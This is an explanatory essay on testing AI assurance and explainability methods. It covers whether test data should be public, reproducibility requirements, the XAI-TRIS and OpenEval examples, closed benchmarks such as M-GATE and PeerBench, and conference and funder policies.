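# Public test datasets and reproducibility in evaluating AI assurance and explainability methods

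## What is tested, and what must be shared to repeat the test

An AI assurance method is a procedure or tool that produces evidence about whether an AI system is fit for use, which may mean safe, fair, robust or simply accurate enough. An explainability method identifies which inputs, features or internal parts of a model led to an output. Hwang, Lee and colleagues note in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) that lenders, hospitals and public services use explanations to justify decisions to the people concerned and to demonstrate compliance with regulation. Both kinds of method can give wrong answers, so they need testing too. Researchers disagree about whether that testing should require public test data.

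Definitions of assurance differ in breadth. In *A survey on artificial intelligence assurance*, Batarseh, Freeman and Huang define it as a process that runs through the whole engineering lifecycle and ensures outcomes that are, among other things, valid, explainable to a layman, unbiased and fair. The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (DSIT), as quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025), describes assurance more loosely as ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems". Under either definition, assurance and explainability overlap in practice because assurance toolkits often include an explainability method.

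### Testing a model and testing a method

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) is a sample report that shows an assurance method applied to mock data and a model that predicts whether a loan applicant will default. The Singapore foundation's toolkit combines three technical tests with a checklist of 85 questions about documentation and process. For the fairness test, the user picks a sensitive feature, here gender, and an error measure, here the false discovery rate, which is the share of applicants the model puts in a class who do not belong there. The software computes the rate for each gender and takes the difference, which should be close to zero. In the sample, the difference is 0.04 for one class and 0.01 for the other. The robustness test disturbs the input data and measures accuracy again, which in the sample falls from 50% to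 26%. The explainability test ranks the eight input features with SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs.

All of these numbers describe the credit model and don't show whether the fairness test works. To find that out, someone would have to run the test on models whose bias is already known, for instance because the testers built it in, and count how often it detects the bias and how often it wrongly reports bias in a fair model. The credit model can be checked against whether each applicant repaid, but the fairness test has to be checked against whether the model discriminates, which is much harder to know. Batarseh and colleagues concede that the validity of an assurance method is difficult to evaluate.

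The same gap between model and method exists in explainability. The most common kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its share in the output. For an image classifier, the features are pixels and the attribution is a heat map laid over the picture. The heat map can mislead even when the classifier is right about every image. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives a two-variable example. A model must recover a signal $s$ from $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where $d$ is an unrelated disturbance. The perfect model computes $x_1 - x_2$, so its weights are 1 and −1. Anyone who reads the size of a weight as importance will credit both inputs equally, although $x_2$ alone carries no information about $s$. Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor variable.

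Whether an explanation should highlight $x_2$ is a matter of definition. The model uses it, but a doctor who sees it highlighted may conclude that it is related to the disease. Whoever builds a test of explanations must settle this before scoring anything, by fixing the ground truth, meaning the answer that counts as correct. A test dataset is the set of examples used to score a method or model, kept separate from the examples used to build it. Each example is a test item. A benchmark is a test dataset together with a scoring rule and a procedure for running the test.

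### One test, step by step

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) is a benchmark for attribution methods that uses synthetic images, so the ground truth is known. It combines four classification problems with three kinds of background to make twelve datasets of 40,000 images each.

First, a program draws images of 64 by 64 pixels, each containing a tetromino, the four-block shape from Tetris. Images in class 0 have a T-shape near the top left, and those in class 1 have an L-shape near the bottom right. The program blends the shape $a$ into background noise $\eta$ (in simplified form, $x = \alpha a + (1-\alpha)\eta$), with a small $\alpha$ so that the shape is faint. Smoothing the noise correlates neighbouring pixels, which turns some background pixels into suppressors. The ground truth is the set of pixels that either shape can occupy, since the absence of a T is as informative as the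 presence of an L.

Clark and colleagues then use 90% of the images for training, 5% for validation and 5% for testing. They train three types of classifier, from a plain logistic regression to a convolutional network, and keep the version of each that does best on the validation images. Each classifier must reach 80% accuracy on the test images, a test of the model that serves only as a precondition.

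Each of sixteen attribution methods then takes a trained classifier and a test image and explains the classification with a heat map, which gives each pixel an importance value. Clark and colleagues keep only the test images that every suitable classifier got right, because it is not obvious what a correct heat map for a wrong answer would look like.

Finally a metric compares the map with the ground truth. The most direct of the three is importance mass accuracy, the share of all importance that falls on ground-truth pixels $F^+$:

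$$\text{IMA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in F^+} s_i}{\sum_{i} s_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the importance of pixel $i$. A map with 60% of its importance on the tetromino pixels scores 0.6. The choice of metric matters even here. A classifier might rely on a single block of the tetromino, and a map that shows only that block would be a correct explanation. It scores a perfect 1 on importance mass accuracy, but poorly on precision, which counts how many of the top-ranked pixels are in the ground truth when the list is as long as the ground truth itself. Clark and colleagues also score four maps that ignore the classifier altogether, among them random numbers and an edge-detection filter, to show what a method has to beat.

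### What a second team needs

To repeat this test, another team needs more than the images.

| Artefact | In the tetromino test | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | 2,000 images per dataset | The team scores the method on other images, and a different result may reflect only the change of material |
| Labels | T or L for each image | The team cannot pick out the correctly classified images, which are the only ones that count |
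| Ground truth | The tetromino pixels | There is nothing to compare the maps with, and only indirect metrics remain |
| Split | 90/5/5, image by image | Images from the original training pile can end up in the new test pile |
| Preprocessing | Smoothing, and scaling to between −1 and 1 | The inputs change; some methods compare each pixel with zero, which is mid-grey on this scale and black on a scale from 0 to 1 |
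| Trained model | Three classifiers with their parameters | A retrained classifier can reach the same accuracy through other pixels, so the correct explanation changes |
| Code and settings of the method | Software library, default parameters | Two programs under one name can produce different maps |
| Code and settings of the metric | Three scoring formulas | The ranking of methods can change |
| Random seeds | For drawing images, training and sampling | The team cannot separate chance variation from a real disagreement |
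| Saved outputs | The attribution maps | If the model later disappears or changes, nobody can check the scores |

The data rows cover several ways a replication can fail. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to repeat 22 studies, mostly of models and algorithms, and recorded the obstacles. Some articles caused problems even though their data were nominally available. In some cases, the dataset online did not match the one in the article. In others, the original researchers had used a subset without specifying which, had not shared their preprocessed version, or had not described the split.

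Synthetic data avoid part of this trouble, because researchers can share the program that generates the images instead of the images themselves. Gjølbye and colleagues followed the XAI-TRIS recipe to test their new attribution method, with the same image size, split and ground truth. Stefan Haufe belongs to both teams, so the repetition was not fully independent. The test procedures also differed, even with the data settled, because Gjølbye and colleagues tuned the settings of every method on the validation images, while Clark and colleagues had mostly kept the defaults.

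Code has a similar weakness. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social network's published source code, cites work on recommender systems in which results changed materially depending on the choice of third-party implementation. It adds that outsiders cannot confirm that disclosed code is the code that runs.

Metric settings are easier to overlook. Most real images come without a ground truth for explanations, so researchers often measure faithfulness instead. They replace the pixels that an attribution ranks highest, run the classifier again, and repeat with the next batch; the faster the classifier's score drops, the better the attribution. Researchers must choose a filler for the removed pixels, and this choice can change the result. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) compares three attribution methods on handwritten digits. With random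 noise as the filler, saliency maps came first with a score of 20.23 (lower is better) and layer-wise relevance propagation came last with 25.19. With blurring as the filler, layer-wise relevance propagation came first with 19.31. Both fillers are common in the literature, so an article that names the metric but not the filler omits a setting that can reverse its conclusion. Researchers also choose the batch size, how to normalise the attributions and how to reduce the curve of scores to one number. Metrics that check a map against a known region have few such settings or none, which is a practical argument for building tests with a ground truth.

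Seeds matter because many explanation methods use random sampling. Computing an exact SHAP value requires $2^{d-1}$ combinations of features for each of $d$ features, or 32,768 per feature for a credit dataset with 16 features. The usual software therefore samples the combinations and fills in "absent" features from a small set of background records. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP repeatedly on the same credit model and rejected applicant. One run gave credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three reasons, while another gave savings, checking account status and credit history. They also found that the training seed tends to cause more disagreement on small datasets, and the explainer's seed on large ones. Publishing both seeds would still not have made the output repeatable, because one of the software's internal seeds had no effect in their setting. Results from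 several runs are therefore more useful to a second team than a single run with its seed.

When a model runs on a company's servers, repeating a test exactly may be impossible. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), a study of rankings for AI agents, keeps the model's answers on file but cannot regenerate them exactly because the requests used no fixed seed. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which uses AI models as stand-ins for human judges of explanations, distinguishes between redoing the analysis from saved data, which a reader can do, and running the models again. Saved outputs let readers check the arithmetic, but not whether the models would produce the same outputs again.

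Tests of assurance methods require much the same list. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) specifies its prediction tasks, the years and US states of its data, splits, seeds, patterns of missing data, candidate methods, metrics and denominators. The denominators matter because "error rate" could mean the rate among all applicants or the rate among rejected ones, which are different numbers.

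### Four types of reproducibility

Gundersen and colleagues sort studies by what the original authors made available. In type R1 (description), a second team has only the article. In R2 (code) it has the article and the code, in R3 (data) the article and the data, and in R4 (experiment) all three. In their trial, R4 studies were far easier to reproduce than R3 studies. They did not attempt R1 or R2 studies because collecting the missing data again was impractical. They treated code released only in compiled form as missing, because nobody can read it.

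They use "reproducibility" to mean that independent investigators reach the same conclusions from what the original authors shared. If the numbers match the original ones, the outcome is reproducible; if they differ but the same analysis supports the same conclusion, the analysis is reproducible. Running someone else's package and getting the same figure is only repeatability, which they regard as insufficient because the code may contain errors or may not do what the article describes. They use "replication" more or less interchangeably with "reproduction", but many other authors use "reproduction" for a repeat on the original data and "replication" for a new study on fresh data. "Reproducibility" has another use in assurance, where AI Verify Foundation lists it among the qualities of the AI system under test.

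The four types are coarse for this purpose. They treat data as a single type, but an explanation test involves training data, test items, labels and ground truth, and authors may release some of these and withhold others. The trained model also has no type of its own.

### Grades of access

Data can also be available to a degree. Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues (2025), in *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape*, propose labels for this. They wrote them for benchmarks of language models, but the labels carry over to tests of methods:

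- public, with labels, for anyone to download
- public without labels, so that nobody can train directly on the answers
- private but open to researchers, often called gated
- closed, for internal or commercial use only
- other arrangements, chiefly benchmarks whose makers keep replacing the items

Withholding labels protects an explanation test less than an ordinary test. In the simplest tetromino dataset, for example, the ground truth is the same for every image, so anyone who has read the paper knows it.

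Some arrangements fall between the grades because they keep the test items closed but let anyone take the test. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype platform for testing attribution methods. Users download the training and validation images and the trained classifier, try out their method on their own computers, and upload its code. The platform runs the code on test images that users never see and posts the score on a leaderboard. Holders of confidential records can offer a similar test through a secure enclave, a processor that keeps data encrypted while computing on it.

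### Who sets the condition, on what, and with which exceptions

Whether test data should be public is therefore too vague a question to answer. Someone has to impose the condition, as publication venues already do. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors in its 2026 Evaluations and Datasets Track to make their datasets available with machine-readable descriptions. Authors of ordinary papers need not release code, but must offer "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility", which can be detailed instructions or access to a hosted model. A funder could attach a condition to a grant, and a regulator could refuse evidence from a method that has no open test behind it. Buyers have leverage too. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the trade body techUK, reports that investors now ask for assurance evidence and that procurement teams are starting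 to write AI governance into contracts. Those demands concern the system on sale, so a buyer who wanted to know whether the assurance method was any good would have to ask for evidence about the method as well.

The condition must also specify which artefact is to be shared. Releasing the metric code takes little effort and exposes nobody. Releasing test items may expose patients or borrowers, or let developers tailor their methods to the test. Someone can therefore consistently demand the release of the code while opposing the release of the test items.

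Gundersen and colleagues would make sharing code and data the default, ask authors to justify any exception, and consider rejecting papers when the reasons are poor. They accept privacy as a good reason, typically in medical research. That exception makes the mandate much weaker, particularly in medicine and lending, where the records are confidential and the methods most need testing.

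## The case for requiring public test data

People who publish a score for an assurance or explainability method know how it did on every test item, but their readers usually see only an average. Supporters of a public-data requirement argue that readers cannot judge a method from an average alone. The most detailed statement of this view is *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Johns Hopkins University, Microsoft Research Asia, Stanford and other institutions. It is about benchmarks for AI models, but most of the reasoning also applies to tests of assurance and explainability methods. The researchers write that without evidence for each item, "validity claims cannot be assessed", and people end up with "unwarranted trust in deployed systems".

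### What public test items make possible

Supporters want readers to be able to check a result without needing help from whoever produced it. If the test items, ground truth and saved outputs are public, a reader can recompute the score and run analyses that the original team did not. Suppose a developer reports that an attribution method puts 60% of its importance on the tetromino pixels. A reader with access to the saved attribution maps might find that the figure is 90% for images of one shape and 30% for images of the other, and trust the method less. NeurIPS applies the same principle to dataset papers, requiring that reviewers be able to get the data "without a personal request to the PI" (principal investigator).

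Public items also let developers run rival methods on the same material. That makes a comparison fairer, and more precise as well, because some images are hard for every method and this shared difficulty cancels out. Suppose methods A and B explain the same $n$ images. Their scores vary from image to image with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the two sets of scores have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the difference between the two averages is

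$$\text{Var}(\bar{A} - \bar{B}) = \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

If the two teams use different images, $\rho$ is zero. If they use the same images and $\rho$ is 0.8, they get the precision that would otherwise take five times as many images. A reader needs the score for each image to work out $\rho$, so published averages are not enough even when both teams used the same dataset.

Outsiders can also find errors in test data when it is public. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes three cases from the UCI repository, an early public archive of machine-learning datasets. German Credit is a sample of bank customers whom a model must class as good or bad risks. Its documentation mixes up or misdescribes the categories of eight variables, including the type of housing. An explanation could therefore identify the right variable as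 the reason for a refusal and still give the applicant false information about it. In the BUPA liver dataset, the last column only marks whether a row belongs to the training or test set. Many highly cited papers treated it as the answer to predict, which made their results meaningless. Iris circulated for years in several versions with slightly different measurements, so published accuracies on it are not strictly comparable.

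These cases also show how slowly public scrutiny can work. German Credit dates from 1994. Groemping, who traced the original papers and rebuilt the code table, donated a corrected version in 2019. By then, the faulty version had become a standard dataset. Longjohn and colleagues conclude that repositories should review datasets before release, number every version and name a person responsible for the data.

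Openness also affects who can do this kind of research. A university group or a small assurance firm can seldom collect its own medical images or loan records, or pay to run hundreds of models. Public test items and model outputs spare it those expenses. But someone still has to build the tests. Snorkel AI's *Closing the Evaluation Gap in Agentic AI* announces $3 million in grants for open benchmarks because the academic and open-source teams behind them "often hit resource constraints". Without such funding, a publication requirement burdens the teams that make test data, even though it helps those that use it.

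### How one survey compares assurance methods

Assurance researchers have no common yardstick for their methods. Batarseh and colleagues, who reviewed work from 1985 to 2021, call the literature a "tangled landscape of conflicting approaches" and note that practitioners struggle to find the best method for their field. They responded with a scoring system. Each work earns one point or none on ten metrics:

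1. It is specific to AI systems.
2. It describes its method formally.
3. It reports successful experimental results.
4. It provides a dataset.
5. It applies to large, real-world systems.
6. It declares success in assuring an AI system.
7. It has no obvious limitations.
8. It generalises to other AI systems.
9. It includes a real-world application.
10. It compares the method with others.

The metrics therefore include data but not code. A work earns the point for data if its method "has a big dataset associated with it for testing". Batarseh and colleagues consider such a dataset important for reproducibility, but their definition does not say that it must be public. In the detailed scores, 86 of 244 entries have the point. The share rises from 3 of 37 entries dated before 2000 to 38 of 62 entries from 2020.

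The total scores do not reliably show which method works better. Authors can earn two points by declaring success, and surveys that ran no experiment can earn the point for comparison. Batarseh and colleagues did not test the methods against each other, and no single dataset would have allowed it, since the methods range from checks on the rules of 1980s expert systems to explanations of neural networks. They recommend designing each assurance method for one branch of AI and one goal. A rule requiring shared test data would also have to be divided by branch and goal.

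The way they published their scores is a better argument for openness than the scores themselves. They released every individual mark as well as the totals and put the data in a public repository, so readers can count the dataset points. Readers can also spot small slips, such as an early paper by Sargent dated 1984 in one table and 1988 in another.

### What an item-level release contains

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes that anyone who publishes a benchmark result should also publish four kinds of record for each item: its content, the test conditions, the model's response and the score statistics. The team built an archive called OpenEval to show how this would work. Each entry contains the item, its reference answer, the benchmark's name and version, and the responses. Each response is tied to one model and its configuration, and has one or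 more scores. The entry records the original item separately from the text the model received, because two teams can word the same question differently. The archive holds more than 160,000 items and 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

For a test of an explainability method, the item would be an image with its ground-truth pixels, and the response would be a heat map. The record would also have to identify both the method and the classifier it explains, because either can change the map.

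The team responds to complaints about the workload that "every benchmark run already generates such data", which researchers then discard once they have the average. Releasing it means converting, checking and uploading files, but nobody has to run the models again. The team concedes that a common archive needs lasting money and staff. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a similar repository, EveryEvalEver, which reduces the work further by accepting incomplete records and automatically converting results from three widely used evaluation programs. However, a record with blank settings may not contain enough information for a second team to repeat the test.

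### Why an average is not enough

Newer models have much higher average scores than older ones on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test designed to be harder than its predecessor, MMLU. Nobody can tell from the averages alone whether the models improved, the test became too easy, or its questions had leaked into the training data.

To look further, the OpenEval team borrowed two statistics from educational testing. The difficulty index $p_i$ is the average share of the available marks that models earn on item $i$, so a high value means an easy item. Discrimination $r_i$ is the correlation, across models, between the score on item $i$ and the total score on all the other items:

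$$r_i = \text{corr}\left(x_i,\ \sum_{j \neq i} x_j\right)$$

Models that do well on the rest of the test also do well on a good item, so its $r_i$ is high. One MMLU item reached 0.84. Two others had values near zero or below, and some models that were strong on the rest of the test did worse on them. Such an item may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the answer key. Among 1,000 MMLU-Pro items, the team found many that were very easy for 72 recent models and some that discriminated poorly even though experts had reviewed them.

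One example comes from bAbI, a set of simple reasoning tasks. In one task, a model reads that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and must say what Emily is afraid of. The team grouped the items by how models' results on them varied together. If the task measured only deduction, the groups should not have depended on the correct answer. Instead, one group contained only items with the answer "sheep", another contained almost only "wolf" items, and the third almost only "mouse" and "cat" items. The task therefore partly measured which animal a model tends to name. Neither an average score nor reading the items without the responses would have revealed this.

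It is less clear how far the focus on averages is to blame for bad evaluation. A shorter abstract of *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* on Microsoft's website calls a "misplaced focus on aggregate model scores" the root cause. The full paper is more cautious. It identifies the failures as badly specified item selection, tests that measure the wrong thing and results that do not generalise, and argues that the focus on averages makes them worse by hiding them. The full paper's position is easier to defend, because publishing the bAbI responses exposes the fault in the task but does not fix it.

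The statistics would also be weaker in a test of methods, since the MMLU analysis used 66 models and the tetromino benchmark compared only sixteen attribution methods. When the true correlation is zero, chance typically moves the estimate by about 0.12 with 66 models and by about 0.26 with sixteen methods. Both figures hold only if the models, or the methods, are independent of one another, but AI models often share training data, as the team acknowledges, and many attribution methods are variants of the same idea. For explanations, item-level records would therefore be more useful for inspecting individual maps than for ranking test items by formula.

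### Auditing contamination, and the permitted exceptions

In reply to the objection that publishing test items makes contamination more likely, the OpenEval team argues that secrecy also makes contamination harder to prevent and detect, because outsiders do not know which items exist or who has used them. With a public list of items and their origins, a developer can search the training data and remove matches. Independent researchers can then use the item-level responses to check the developer's claim. They might look for a model that solves items every comparable model misses, or compare its results on public items with those on a withheld set, after allowing for differences in difficulty. The team treats such signals only as grounds for investigation, since an unusual result can have an innocent cause.

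This reply works better for careless developers than for dishonest ones, who can train on the public items without disclosing it. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) introduces a system for publishing results openly on the company's model-sharing platform, but concedes that the system will not stop developers from training on test sets. It claims only that open results make "the game visible", and it calls closed evaluations with published results "still crucial".

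The position paper allows for exceptions too. It asks for release "whenever legally and ethically feasible", and the arrangement depends on the obstacle:

- Where privacy or a licence rules out public release but permits sharing, researchers can register, prove their identity or affiliation if necessary, and accept terms of use. Registration does not override the law or the licence.
- To protect the benchmark itself, its makers can withhold some items for periodic retesting, or publish everything after an embargo of, for example, one evaluation cycle. They should announce the schedule in advance, and private or licensed material stays under control after the embargo ends.

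With these exceptions, the proposal is milder than its title suggests. The team wants item-level release to become a "community norm" but doesn't name any organization that would reject a paper or product without it. The team also admits that nobody has yet shown how well the safeguards work in practice.

### What a conference, a journal and a funder require

NeurIPS requires authors who present a new dataset to give reviewers access when they submit and to make the data public by the deadline for the final version. The organisers can reject a paper without review if reviewers don't have access to the data, and may remove it from the conference and the proceedings if the data isn't public in time. The same rules apply to synthetic datasets. Authors must also release code when their main contribution is a reusable tool, such as a benchmark suite or a data generator. For analytical work, they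 may withhold the code if the paper explains enough for reviewers to judge the claims.

In its answers to authors, NeurIPS (2026) lists two exceptions to making data public. Authors may keep a private hold-out set as long as the public portion is the main contribution. They may also restrict access to approved users when the public good requires it, as with sensitive medical records, but the approval procedure must be quick, open to a large section of the public and secure for many years. The organisers' model is PhysioNet, where users must first learn how to handle data about human subjects. Authors may not use this exception to shield data behind a transfer agreement. NeurIPS also expects restrictions in some cases, and tells reviewers that a child-safety dataset without appropriate access controls may need an ethics review.

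These rules are stricter for people who build tests than for people who use them. A team presenting a new benchmark for explanations must publish the benchmark, but a team presenting a new attribution method with supporting experiments belongs in the main track, where the looser rule for ordinary papers applies.

A journal can require authors to declare whether their data is available without requiring them to release it. The survey by Batarseh and colleagues in the *Journal of Big Data* has a declaration headed "Availability of data and materials", which links to their public repository. But if a journal requires only a declaration, an author with confidential records can comply by stating that they are confidential, without releasing them.

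A funder can make openness a condition of its grants. Innovate UK's *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets* is a 2026 competition run by the British innovation agency for projects that cost between £500,000 and £750,000, in health and life sciences or in advanced materials. Winners must release an open package containing a task definition, an evaluation protocol, a benchmark dataset, documentation and software that lets third parties run the test. They must also build a larger annotated dataset, and the benchmark must be a representative subset of it. They may keep the larger dataset behind a commercial licence, which the agency encourages because it rejects projects that produce no defensible intellectual property. The only information they must withhold is identifying details in health projects, where any released data must be anonymised or de-identified.

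The split gives data owners a reason to take part, but outsiders who see only a slice of the data will have difficulty checking that it represents the whole. The competition also offers limited help to small academic teams, because universities may join a project but not lead one. It funds tests of AI models, so a project team would have to add ground truth for explanations on its own initiative.

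### Whether a mandate narrows what researchers study

A mandate could also change what researchers study. If a conference or a regulator accepts only methods tested on public data, researchers have a reason to study whatever data is freely available. Research on explanations would then favour synthetic images and old credit tables over hospital records. Longjohn and colleagues describe a similar pattern in machine learning generally, where researchers choose the datasets that earlier papers used, tune their methods to them and overlook other good ones. A popular benchmark may also be a poor measure of its subject. GLUE, for example, became a common test of language understanding although it consists mainly of matching sequences of text. Longjohn and colleagues warn that concentrating on a few datasets can "bias long-term research directions".

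They regard this as a reason to improve public repositories. Detailed descriptions and search by task or data type would help researchers find little-used datasets. Repositories could also host "living" datasets, whose makers keep adding items and removing faulty ones, although scores from different dates would not be directly comparable. Defenders of a mandate can add that researchers crowded onto a few datasets out of habit, before anyone required them to use public data. They can also point to new rewards for building datasets, such as the NeurIPS track or the Neurosymbolic AI Journal's *Special Call for Neurosymbolic Benchmark Papers*, which invites submissions of new benchmarks with their tasks, metrics and datasets.

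This reply is convincing for fields that already have plenty of public data, but better search doesn't help in fields where the record holders release none. In those fields, a mandate will narrow research unless it accepts controlled access, as NeurIPS does for medical data, or somebody funds new open datasets. Innovate UK's competition funds such datasets for health and materials but not for lending, so a researcher who wants to test explanations of loan decisions may well have to use German Credit again.

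## The case for keeping test items closed and publishing the rest

Some researchers accept nearly all of these demands but would normally keep test items hidden while they are in use, publishing only the methods, the results and a few samples. The OpenEval team would allow this only as an exception. Nobody can train a system on hidden items or tune its settings to score well on them. A hidden test should therefore stay useful for longer, which matters because good items are expensive. The best-documented examples are benchmarks for AI models, not for assurance or explainability methods.

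Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put the reasoning into a formula. The power of item $j$ to tell systems apart is

$$d_j = \phi(\theta_j - c)\,(1 - z_j)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the difficulty of the item, $c$ is the capability of the best current systems, and $z_j$ is the item's exposure on a scale from 0 to 1. The function $\phi$ peaks when difficulty matches capability, because an item that every system solves reveals as little as one that none can solve. Exposure reduces whatever power remains, so an item with $z_j = 0.5$ has lost half of it.

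Secrecy keeps $z_j$ low but doesn't stop $c$ from rising, so even a hidden test becomes less useful as systems improve. Its makers then need harder items and scarcer experts to write them. As evidence that such experts are scarce, Esposito and Zhang use pay data from micro1, a platform that recruits professionals for AI evaluation work. Most of these professionals earn more per hour there than in their main jobs, and the premium is about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. The data support the claim that hard items are costly to replace, but they don't measure how quickly an item loses its value after publication.

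### What M-GATE withholds and releases

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) applies this policy to a benchmark of language models' command of 30 languages. In one task, a model must decide whether a sentence is grammatical. In the other, it translates an English sentence into another language and back, and three AI models from different providers grade how much of the meaning survived.

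The team, from RWS TrainAI, withholds:

- the grammar sentences for each language
- the English source sentences for the translation task
- the intended meaning of each source sentence, and the notes that anchor the grading

It releases:

- the task designs and the exact prompts
- the procedures for writing, checking and selecting items
- the grading rubric, the composition of the judge panel and the protocol for checking the panel against human graders
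- the results for every model and configuration, on a public leaderboard
- ten to twenty sample grammar sentences per language and some sample translation items, none of which ever belonged to the live test

It also plans to release a simplified version of its testing software.

The published procedures show how the test items were chosen, which readers could not learn from the items alone. The linguists kept only grammar sentences that at least two models on a fixed panel had got wrong, so the panel models were bound to do badly. Two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o, are among the lowest scorers, and readers who know about the selection can discount those scores.

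The samples are less informative because they come from material outside the live test and may be easier than the sentences that produced the scores. The live sentences are the hardest that the linguists could find, and this selection greatly lowers scores. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.36 on the live sentences and 0.94 on sentences that the linguists had checked but not selected for difficulty.

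M-GATE also tests an evaluation method, its own judge panel. Three professional linguists graded 300 of the round-trip translations without seeing the panel's grades. The average human grade correlated with the average panel grade at 0.78, slightly above the typical correlation of 0.71 between two linguists. Burkert and colleagues argue that readers can therefore trust the scores without inspecting the items. The argument is reasonable for the translation task, although outsiders cannot repeat the check on the same sentences. It doesn't cover the grammar task, where readers have to trust the linguists' labels.

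The items are also not completely secret. To test a model, Burkert and colleagues must send them to the company that runs it. They use terms that forbid storing the items or training on them when a provider offers such terms, but some providers don't. The team doesn't currently replace its items, so each test exposes them further. However, it doesn't send the answers, and a company that kept the sentences would still need expert linguists to work out which ones contain errors.

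Burkert and colleagues accept that nobody else can reproduce an exact score, but they expect that an independent team could build a comparable set of items from the published procedures. For the live test, this is close to the weakest of Gundersen and colleagues' four types of reproducibility, in which the second team has only the article.

### Disclosure duties for procedures

Esposito and Zhang turn the policy into a proposal for regulation. They model a benchmark's validity $B$ from one period to the next:

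$$B_{\text{next}} = (1-\delta)\,B_{\text{now}} + A$$

The first term is the validity that remains, and $\delta$ is the share lost as systems improve and items become exposed. The second term, $A$, is renewal, which grows with access to expert labour, investment and accountability. Publishing items therefore lowers validity by increasing exposure, while publishing procedures raises it by increasing accountability.

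They conclude that disclosure duties should apply to procedures, governance, credentials and validity tests, but "not necessarily to live item pools". An organisation that cites a benchmark score as evidence of regulatory compliance would have to disclose:

- how difficult the items are and how the difficulty is spread
- whether anyone has tested the benchmark for contamination
- the credentials and pay structure of the experts who wrote the hardest items
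- the date of the last substantive update

The two kinds of openness have opposite effects because of how Esposito and Zhang set up the equation. In their model, accountability depends only on open procedures and on independence from the companies under test, with no term for outsiders who read the items and find wrong answers. If the model included such a term, publishing items would both damage and improve a benchmark, and the net effect would depend on how many errors the items contain. They acknowledge that revealing items may help reproducibility, but they leave this benefit out of the equation.

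Esposito and Zhang don't defend secrecy on its own. A private benchmark with undisclosed procedures is open to capture, meaning that a company with a stake in the scores can shape the test in its own favour. It can do this without altering any score, by influencing which abilities the test covers, which failures it leaves out and when unfavourable items are retired. They call transparency "a weak governance instrument" and also want public funding and legal independence for the institutions that run the tests.

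### Who controls a closed test

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, object that private benchmarks "shift epistemic authority to the curator". The curator alone decides who can take the test, when the items change and how to score the answers. Outsiders cannot tell whether a higher score reflects a better system or a favourable choice of items, and the test depends on the curator's continued funding and goodwill. M-GATE is open about its procedures but still gives its team this kind of control. For example, a company that wants a score for an unreleased model has to arrange a collaboration with the team.

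Wohnig and colleagues would nevertheless keep live items secret. Their remedy is to divide the curator's power among many people and to publish every item after use. They have built a prototype called PeerBench, which works as follows:

1. A contributor writes a private test and a scoring program, and registers a hash of both. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it.
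2. The registered models take the test. The contributor scores the answers and keeps the logs.
3. At least three reviewers see small random portions of the test as images they cannot copy. They rerun the scoring and rate the test's quality. Their ratings and the contributor's reputation determine how much the test counts towards a model's total score.
4. The platform continually retires tests and publishes them with the answers, scores and reviews. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the published test is the one the models took. Retired tests no longer count in new evaluations.

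In the full design, contributors and reviewers also put down a deposit, which they lose if they cheat. Developers can practise on retired items, while certified scores are based on fresh hidden items. Wohnig and colleagues propose an exam board with rotating members from several institutions, which would publish statistics on the topics and difficulty of each hidden test.

The fingerprint proves that a test did not change after registration, but not that the contributor kept it from a friendly developer or wrote no other tests. A contributor could draft ten tests, try them privately on several models and register the one that favours a particular company. Wohnig and colleagues rely on other contributors' scores to reveal such manipulation. The reviewers are a weaker safeguard than they seem, because their reputation depends on how closely their ratings match the consensus, even when the consensus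 is wrong. A central server still assigns the reviews and publishes the rankings.

Another difficulty is that the prototype scores each model as it arrives, so a company's new model may face items its older models have already seen. Wohnig and colleagues consider it fairer to give every model the same unseen test on the same day and then discard the items. But developers would have to wait for the next test date, and contributors would have to supply new items much faster.

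### FrontierMath: funding, access and errors

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. Professional mathematicians wrote its problems, and Epoch kept nearly all of them unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them. Epoch did not mention in the announcement that OpenAI had paid for the work.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and can read the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a 50-problem holdout set. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

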